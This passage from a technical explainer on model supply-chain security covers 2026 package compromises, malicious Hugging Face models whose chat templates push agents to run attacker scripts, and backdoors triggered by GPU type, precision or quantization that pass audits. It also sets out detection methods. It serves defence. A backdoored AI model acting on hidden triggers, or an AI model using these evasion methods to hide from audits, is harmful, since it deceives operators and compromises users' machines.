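That is about 21 alerts a month, at most one of which is for a malicious change. Someone who has just dismissed 20 harmless alerts may not check the next one carefully. The monitoring would also miss one malicious change in ten.

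With exact matching, false alarms come from a different source, namely legitimate changes that nobody recorded or that somebody recorded wrongly. If the malicious change has no approval, it always appears in the unexplained drift. How easily an investigator can find it there depends on how well the staff keep records:

| Legitimate changes without a correct record | False alarms a month | Share of alerts that are real |
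|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 100 | 1% |
| 1% | About 20 | 5% |
| 0.1% | About 2 | 33% |
| 0.01% | About 0.2 | 83% |

So exact matching isn't necessarily better. An operator whose staff fail to record one change in 20 would get far more false alarms than the detector produced. But the operator can reduce these false alarms, unlike the detector's, for instance by having the release system propose a record for every deployment and a second person check it.

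The calculation also assumes that a rollout counts as one change. If the record for a 12-file model on 40 servers went missing, the monitoring system would detect drift in 480 files, which it should report in a single alert.

The most important assumption is that the malicious change has no approval. If half of all attackers could get their changes approved, exact matching would catch only the other half, however good the records were. Incidents from 2026 include both approved and unapproved malicious changes.

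### LiteLLM and the missing release run

LiteLLM is a Python library and gateway that passes requests to many companies' language models, so it often holds the access keys for all of them. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 appeared on PyPI on 24 March and stayed there for about 40 minutes. Early evidence suggested that the attacker had bypassed the official release process and uploaded the packages directly. The company believes the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner it used in its release checks.

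Both versions contained code to steal passwords and keys. Version 1.82.8 also added a start-up file, litellm_init.pth, which is a real example of the second change in the table above. *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed reports that this file was 34,628 bytes long and stole credentials every time Python started.

The rule works well here because LiteLLM could have compared the versions on PyPI with its release runs and found two versions with no matching run. A similar mismatch occurred in May, when attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python library. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) records that version 2.4.6 had no tag, commit or release run in the project's repository.

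Operators could also have caught the change. An operator who had approved the digests of version 1.82.6 would have seen both malicious versions as unexplained drift. People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, were unaffected because the image's build pinned dependencies, installing specified versions instead of the newest.

But approving "the latest LiteLLM" would have let the malicious package through, and so would copying its digest from PyPI during those 40 minutes. The check also has to happen before installation, because an hourly scan would have reported the new start-up file only after the file had sent the server's keys to the attacker.

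Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out that reviewing LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed the attack, because that code was clean. It cites AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's account that people discovered the attack only because a bug in the malware crashed a machine. Mozilla.ai, which offers a competing product, recommends trusted publishing, in which a registry accepts uploads from a named automated workflow and the publisher has no stored password that could be stolen. That would have helped against this attacker, but within two months other attackers were publishing malware through trusted publishing.

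### Mir2k and the template that changed later

In the next case, the publisher was the attacker. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the following day, the models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The number of people affected may be lower, because one person can download a model several times.

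An account called Mir2k published two "uncensored" models with a remote access trojan, a Windows program that gives an attacker control of the machine, hidden after the weights. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts of the file listed in its header, so the trojan did nothing by itself. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the upload dates as 22 and 24 November. On 26 November, Mir2k rewrote both models' chat templates. From then on, the models began every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

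Whether an integrity baseline could reveal the change depends on when the operator recorded it. An operator who downloaded a model before 26 November and again afterwards would have found a different digest and no approval for the change. The new digest alone wouldn't prove tampering, because publishers do correct templates after release. Comparing the two templates would, because the new one contained an instruction to open every answer with a system command, which no legitimate correction would add.

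However, ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that the earlier copy already contained the trojan and lacked only the trigger. An operator who rejected the update would have avoided the malicious instructions but kept the trojan in the approved file. Someone who first downloaded the model after the rewrite would have seen no drift. To find the trojan, they would have had to check whether the file continued past the end of its weights, as Düzgün's scanning tool does.

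The other account, timdedid, published three models with a backdoor much like the laboratory ones described earlier. When a user typed "What is", the template added a hidden instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Attackers have therefore started using template backdoors on a public hub.

By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available from Ollama's model library, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file by its SHA-256 digest, without downloading the model. Operators can also use digests to search their own disks for the files.

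### Miasma and releases with valid provenance

Miasma is a worm (a self-spreading program) that steals developers' credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of their software. It mostly spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Security companies reported that the malicious packages carried valid provenance, a signed record of the repository, commit and workflow that produced a package. If so, the changes came with much of the evidence operators normally use to approve them.

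The affected organisations confirm most of this, but not all of it in every case. An attack known as Mini Shai-Hulud, which Red Hat treats as another name for the same malware kit, hit TanStack on 11 May. TanStack's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), confirms that the attacker published 84 versions of 42 packages through the project's legitimate trusted-publisher identity, without changing the publishing workflow.

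Red Hat's npm packages were compromised next, on 1 June. *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (Red Hat, 2026) confirms that malware in a code-editor extension compromised a GitHub account, which the attacker used to push unauthorised commits. Red Hat identified 32 compromised packages and found none of them in its product builds. The bulletin doesn't mention provenance, but Microsoft (2026) reports that the packages carried authentic provenance signatures because the legitimate workflow had published them.

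On 14 July, the open-source project AsyncAPI's own pipeline published five malicious versions with valid provenance. This is the clearest confirmation that malware can be released this way. The method is therefore well established, but it is less clear which attacks belong to one campaign. Microsoft describes the AsyncAPI malware as a Miasma program, while AsyncAPI considers it only minimally related to the Miasma family, although the malware used the name.

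In AsyncAPI's case, the provenance also named the correct repository, workflow and commit, but an attacker had pushed that commit with the credentials of the project's automation account. A monitoring system that looked for a release run, as in the LiteLLM example, would have found a genuine one.

Other details did look suspicious. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* found that one malicious Red Hat package came from a branch named "oidc-b67eedca", so an operator who accepted releases only from the main branch would have rejected it. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used provenance standard, found that both TanStack runs that published malware had ended in failure. An alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. An attacker who knows about these checks can evade them by using the main branch and letting the run finish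 successfully.

The time of a change is even weaker evidence. In a related attack on one of Microsoft's repositories, the malicious commit was falsely dated to 2020, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. Monitoring should rely on when its own system first recorded a file rather than on a date an attacker can set.

That repository also shows why restoring files may not end an attack. NSFOCUS reports that attackers had used the same account to compromise a related package 17 days earlier, and that either nobody had replaced the stolen credentials or the worm had captured them again. Microsoft has confirmed less, telling Expert Insights for *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) that it temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content" and restored them all after review.

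AsyncAPI had a similar problem over a few hours. Its maintainers found the attacker's original exploit at 06:09, an hour before the first malicious package came out at 07:10. But they didn't remove the automation account's privileges until 08:40, ten minutes after the last package came out.

As with PyTorch and Lightning, none of the affected organisations reports a change to a model's answers, but model operators use the same kinds of release system. The May attack also reached the AI company Mistral, which traced malicious versions of its client libraries to an affected developer's device (Mistral, 2026).

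### What separate approvers, rebuilds and waiting add

When an attacker controls the release system, the operator needs evidence from outside it, most simply a second person's approval. AsyncAPI says that its pipeline published whatever reached certain branches without an approval step, and that its branch rules did not apply to administrators, including the automation account. Trusted publishing checked where a release came from but not whether the code was sound. Requiring approval from someone whose account the pipeline couldn't use would have forced the attacker to compromise or deceive that person too.

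Reviewers may not be hard to deceive. In one AsyncAPI package, the attacker put about 700 spaces before the malicious code to push it off the edge of the screen. In another, they added about 15,000 characters of scrambled code to a single line. They also flooded the project with spam requests to keep the maintainers busy. Checking only that a digest matches the expected one would not have revealed the malicious code, so approval should be based on a comparison of the contents, preferably with a tool that highlights very long lines and large new files.

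An independent rebuild checks whether a package matches its source. It would have exposed the malicious code in LiteLLM, because the source was clean. According to SLSA, it would also have worked for TanStack, where the attacker had poisoned the project's build cache, which a separate rebuilder would not have shared. It would not have helped with AsyncAPI, because the malicious code was in the commit and the rebuild would have included it.

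Nobody can rebuild trained weights this way, so for those operators have to depend more on approvers and audits.

Delayed adoption means refusing a new version until it has been public for some time. Microsoft recommends an npm setting that enforces a minimum age. The malicious LiteLLM packages were available for 40 minutes, Mistral's Python package for about three hours, and AsyncAPI's for at most four hours and 20 minutes, so a one-day wait would have avoided all of them. Pinning has a similar effect because new versions aren't installed automatically. Red Hat's *Multiple Supply Chain Attacks against npm Packages*, which covers other attacks, credits pinning as the main reason that no compromised version entered the company's products.

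The table compares these measures, assuming a three-day wait.

| Incident | Second approver at the publisher | Independent rebuild | Three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | No, the attacker bypassed the release process | Yes, the source was clean | Yes |
| Mir2k | No, the publisher was the attacker | Yes, if the operator converts the original weights instead | No, the files stayed online for longer |
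| TanStack | Probably not, the malicious code ran inside an ordinary release run | Yes, on separate machines | Yes |
| AsyncAPI | Yes, if the approver noticed the code | No, the commit itself was malicious | Yes |

If a publisher can edit a model after uploading it, the waiting period has to restart with every edit. Mir2k's first model was four days old when its template changed, so an operator who counted from the original upload would have accepted the new template immediately.

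Waiting also delays security fixes, which is another reason to have an emergency procedure that still requires the second approver. Waiting helps only if somebody else finds the problem first. The malware in these packages began stealing or contacting its controllers almost immediately, which gave other people something to notice. A backdoor in model weights that activates only on a rare trigger gives them much less to notice, and could easily remain undiscovered for longer than any delay an operator would accept.

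## Does an unchanged model file mean unchanged behaviour?

Approvals, rebuilds and waiting periods control changes to files, but a model's behaviour can change while its weight file stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's Grok chatbot on the social network X. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

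A system prompt is text, so an operator can add it to the baseline. The arithmetic that produces an answer from the weights is harder to hash, and it varies between machines.

### Why the same weights give different answers

Computers store fractions and very large numbers with limited precision, so they often have to round the result of an addition. The order of the additions can therefore matter. At 32-bit precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so

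(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

At 64-bit precision, both lines give 1.

A large language model performs billions of additions for each token, and the hardware and software determine their order. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran one short calculation, whose exact answer was 1, on two NVIDIA GPUs. The A100 returned about 0.99999994 and the newer H100 about 0.99999905, because the GPUs used different kernels, which grouped the numbers differently.

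The answer can also vary on a single machine. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the kernels group their sums. The same prompt can therefore get a different answer when other people start using the service. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes this batch-size effect as the largest source of variation between runs.

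These differences are usually too small to affect the next token. But if two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the same input 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though they had turned off random sampling so that the model always picked the highest-scoring token.

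Some numerical differences are faults. InfoQ (2025) reports that in August 2025 a hidden compiler bug affected Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, sometimes stopping the model from choosing its most likely token. A digest of the weights would have matched throughout, because the bug was in the compiler. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that the company fixed the problem by using an exact, higher-precision method for selecting tokens. Its engineers suspected that the bug had also affected Claude Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it there.

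### Hardware and batch size as triggers

Ordinary rounding differences affect whichever inputs happen to be close to a tie, but an attacker who can edit the weights can choose both the input and the machine that gives the wrong answer.

Möller and colleagues modified three image classifiers so that the same model would label an image differently on different GPUs, and tested them on five NVIDIA GPU configurations. They first adjusted the weights until the classifier scored two labels almost equally for one chosen image. They then made small changes, such as reordering the weights or flipping a few bits, until the classifier gave that image different labels on two GPUs. This worked more than 90 percent of the time for almost every pair of GPUs, and the edited models typically kept 99.8 percent of their original performance. In a harder test, where the classifier had to misclassify the image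 on one GPU type only, the success rate was between 64 and 99 percent.

A company that develops on one type of GPU and serves customers on another is exposed to this attack. If a customer reported a wrong answer, an engineer could run the same file on the same image in the development lab and find nothing wrong. But the attack changes the answer only for images chosen in advance. Its success rate stayed above 50 percent for up to four images per model and then fell, so it is much more limited than a trigger phrase that works in any prompt.

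Changing the batch size stopped some of these backdoors and left others intact. Running the model at mixed precision cut the success rate to between 10 and 25 percent. Fine-tuning worked best, since a single step on clean data reduced the rate to 6 percent or less. But fine-tuning produces a new file, so the operator would have to approve new digests.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and made a model misclassify nearly everything in the wrong environment. They added a few neurons to a network that reads handwritten digits. These neurons compute sums like the one above, whose result depends on the precision or the order of the additions, and the result switches the backdoor on or off. The table gives the accuracy of one such network, with the same weights, in two software libraries:

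| Images per batch | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

An auditor who tested this network on a GPU in batches of ten would have found it almost perfect, even though it would have given almost entirely wrong answers to a customer who sent the same GPU one image at a time.

The study was mainly about formal verification, in which a program tries to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, and all of them missed the backdoor that depended on precision. The verifiers analyse the network as if its arithmetic were exact, but the deployed network rounds. A proof could cover the deployed network if it used the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations, so the operator would need to know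 all of these and keep them fixed.

### Weight2Shell

In November 2026 the security company CertiK published *Weight2Shell*, which describes a test of a language model that could act on a computer. The researchers connected their own model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and typed "hello Mr Andersen". The Calculator program opened when the model ran on a Mac, but on an NVIDIA A100 the agent only replied politely. The weight files on the two machines had the same SHA-256 digests, and the model did not check the name of the device.

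The attack exploits a difference in how the two systems handle extremely small numbers. The researchers doubled 4,096 values, each plus or minus 2⁻¹³⁰ (about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁰). The A100 returned the correct result every time, and the Mac returned zero every time.

Such small values normally don't affect an answer, so CertiK had to train the model to respond to them. It first trained an open 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to request a tool, then trained a gate inside the model to suppress that request on the A100. On the Mac, where the tiny values become zero, the gate presumably stops working and the model requests the tool.

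Opening Calculator is harmless, but Codex had permission to run commands in both tests. CertiK advises auditing a model on the hardware where it will run. An auditor who tested this model only on an A100 could have sent the exact greeting and seen a normal reply.

### Backdoors that appear after quantization

An attacker can also use quantization as the trigger. Quantization rounds weights, so a range of values becomes the same number. If a format keeps one decimal place, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can therefore train a model that misbehaves when quantized, then adjust the full-precision weights within these ranges until the full-precision model behaves well. The adjustments don't change the quantized model, so it still misbehaves.

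According to *ReQOR* (2026), attackers have aimed to make the quantized model insert their content into its answers, refuse harmless requests, or comply with harmful requests that the original would refuse. The user does not have to type anything special for this to happen. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that most earlier backdoor research assumed that people test a model in the same form in which they deploy it.

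Whether the digest changes depends on when quantization happens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes an attack on the GGUF format, where conversion produces a new file with a new digest. But that file is a correct conversion of the approved weights, so repeating the conversion exactly would reproduce the backdoor.

Serving software can also quantize weights as it loads them, without changing any file. *AGENTQ* (2026) tested an agent at 16-bit and 4-bit precision, using the same weights on disk. The user asked for the return on a $1,000 investment. Both versions called the correct calculator tool in all ten runs, but the 4-bit version also called an unwanted diagnostic tool every time, and the 16-bit version never did. The runs had no random sampling, so ten are not much stronger evidence than one, but the switch from 16 to 4 bits clearly changed what the agent did.

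*ReQOR* proposes a repair that uses ordinary requests to find internal changes caused by quantization, so the defender does not need to know the attack. A simpler precaution is to audit the quantized model itself.

### What to record about the runtime

A baseline for behaviour has to include the conditions under which somebody tested the model. The attacks and faults above suggest at least these entries:

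| What to record | Evidence that it can change the answers |
|---|---|
| GPU model, and whether several users share it through partitioning | Hardware triggers found by Möller and colleagues and CertiK |
| Number format and quantization method | *AGENTQ*, and the precision backdoor of Szász and colleagues |
| Versions of the compiler, kernels, driver and serving software | The bug at Anthropic, and the malicious compiler in *ImpNet* |
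| Range of batch sizes, and number of GPUs that share the model | The batch-size backdoor of Szász and colleagues |
| System prompt, chat template and sampling settings | The Grok incidents, and the template backdoors described earlier |

The entry about partitioning matters because Möller and colleagues found that a whole A100 and a partition of an A100, which use the same chip, gave different results for some models and identical results for others.

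The operator should approve these settings as a combination. A company with three types of GPU and two number formats has six combinations, and an audit of one is weak evidence about the other five. If a cloud provider moves the model from an A100 to an H100, monitoring should report drift even though every file still matches the baseline. Hardware attestation can confirm some of these settings, such as which GPU and software image a server is using.

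Reducing the variation also helps. SGLang offers a deterministic mode with kernels that group their sums the same way for any batch size. On fixed hardware and software, an operator could then repeat a request and expect exactly the same numbers, so any difference would need an explanation.

### Comparing answers on fixed prompts

An operator can also record a model's behaviour directly. The simplest way is to choose some reference prompts, save the model's next-token probabilities for each, and measure them again later.

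Tanveer compared the backdoored Phi-2 with the clean model on eight prompts. The mean KL divergence from the clean model was 0.000015, and both models had the same most likely next token at every position. Tanveer also fine-tuned GPT-2 twice on the same text with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The mean divergence between those two harmless models was 0.0566, about 3,770 times as large.

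The figures for the backdoor and for normal variation come from different models, so they don't establish that the backdoor is thousands of times smaller than normal variation and therefore undetectable. Phi-2 has 22 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and nobody measured how much two honest versions of Phi-2 would differ. Tanveer says the comparison provides context and is not a calibrated noise level for Phi-2.

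The comparison also doesn't suit an operator who expects no change at all, because separate training runs produce different weights and should give different answers. Two copies of the same Phi-2 file should differ only through rounding, and not at all on a deterministic server. There, an operator would detect a divergence of 0.000015 by comparing probabilities, but would miss it by comparing only the most likely tokens.

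Phi-2 was also the exception in Tanveer's tests, where it was the only one of the six edited models with full measurements to stay below the limit of 0.01 on every prompt. An edited Phi-4-mini had a mean divergence of 4.678 and predicted ordinary text so badly that almost any test would have exposed the edit.

### Detecting changes from outside

Customers of a commercial service usually can't see the model files or the hardware, so researchers have looked for cheap ways to detect a change from the model's answers alone.

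Log probability tracking, the method of Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The method repeats the request several times at two different dates and averages the values for each token. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two averages for token *i*, and the replies include *m* different tokens, the test statistic is

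*S* = (1/*m*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

To test whether *S* is larger than chance would explain, the method repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two dates and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large as *S*.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models, with changes ranging from one step of fine-tuning to the removal of all the weights. The AUC in the table is the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

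| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Statistical comparison of 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints, each a model offered by one provider, for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers declined to give details, so nobody knows how many were false alarms. The method cannot distinguish a change of model from a change of GPU, and only 23 percent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities it needs.

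*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the reply. It searches for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output. With random sampling turned off, an unchanged model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, so the model then gives the same token every time.

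Suppose two tied tokens each appear half the time. Three replies from an unchanged model will all be the same with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25 percent, so a test that used a single prompt would raise far too many false alarms. With ten replies, the probability falls to 0.2 percent. The researchers instead use five prompts with three replies each, and average the difference from 50 earlier replies to each prompt.

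This gave an AUC of 0.9, compared with 0.61 for the best other text-only method at the same cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters. However, the method needs suitable prompts, and a search found them for only 78 percent of 131 endpoints.

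### Replaying answers on a trusted copy

A checker who has the model's weights can use a stronger test, Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues. It runs the provider's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. Providers usually choose tokens with some randomness, but a random number generator gives the same sequence if it starts from the same seed. A checker who knows the seed can therefore work out which token the provider should have chosen at each position.

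The trusted copy gives each token *t* a score

*s*(*t*) = ℓ(*t*) + *T* · *g*(*t*)

where ℓ(*t*) is the model's own score, *g*(*t*) is the random number for that token and *T* is the temperature, which sets the amount of randomness. The token with the highest score should win. If the trusted copy picks *t*′ and the provider reported *t*, the difference is

δ = *s*(*t*′) − *s*(*t*)

δ is zero when the tokens match, which happened more than 98 percent of the time for honest providers. Rounding can cause a mismatch between two tokens with almost equal scores, but δ is then usually small. The method averages δ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

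The next table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models tested, counting only alarm thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. As before, a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Provider's departure from the agreed setup | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
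| KV cache quantized to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The temperature change went undetected because the researchers had accepted several GPU setups as legitimate, and the normal differences between them hid it. When the provider and the checker used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change. An accurate record of the runtime therefore makes behavioural checks more sensitive.

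A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal values and can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens. But the provider has to save and send those values.

Replaying an answer takes one pass through the model, which is faster than generating it, and the checker needs to replay only a random sample. Cryptographic proofs would give stronger guarantees but are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. Their replay method doesn't help customers of closed models, who have no trusted copy of the model to replay answers on, and they have not tested it with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation.

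A high score does not show what caused it. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B and found that three differed noticeably from the reference. Two of the three used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference.

### The odds of finding a rare trigger

The tests of these methods covered fine-tuning, pruning, noise, quantization and wrong settings, but not backdoors. A backdoor can be much harder to find because it may affect almost no ordinary requests.

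Suppose that one prompt in a billion activates a backdoor, and a tester tries a million random prompts. The chance of activating it at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 percent. A 95 percent chance would take about three billion prompts. At 100 tokens per prompt and $3 per million tokens, that would cost around $900,000, and the tester would still have to recognise the bad answer among three billion others.

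A tester's chance of hitting the trigger can also be far lower than one in a billion. If the trigger is four particular tokens in a row, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a random sequence of four tokens has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of matching it. Real prompts are not random, but an attacker can choose words that people never put together. The trigger may also work on only one type of GPU.

Tests on ordinary prompts can expose a backdoor in the weights, because editing the weights usually shifts some output probabilities slightly. Conditional backdoors in the chat template or the computation graph have no such side effects.

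An operator can check for a backdoor without guessing its trigger by replaying real requests on a trusted copy of the model and comparing the answers. If a replayed request contains the trigger, the two answers should differ sharply. An operator who replays 1 percent of requests has only a 1 percent chance of catching a single triggered request, but a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 100. The trusted copy must not have the same backdoor, or the answers will match. Running some replays on different hardware and at full precision also helps, because a copy that imitates the production server exactly would also reproduce a backdoor like Weight2Shell.

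Behavioural checks are much better at catching changes that affect many answers. They can reveal a cheaper model behind the same name, an unannounced switch to 4-bit weights, or a compiler bug like Anthropic's. They also catch careless attackers. Dabholkar and colleagues backdoored image-screening models, one of which labelled every picture safe after conversion to 4 bits. An operator would have noticed this by trying a few unsafe pictures.
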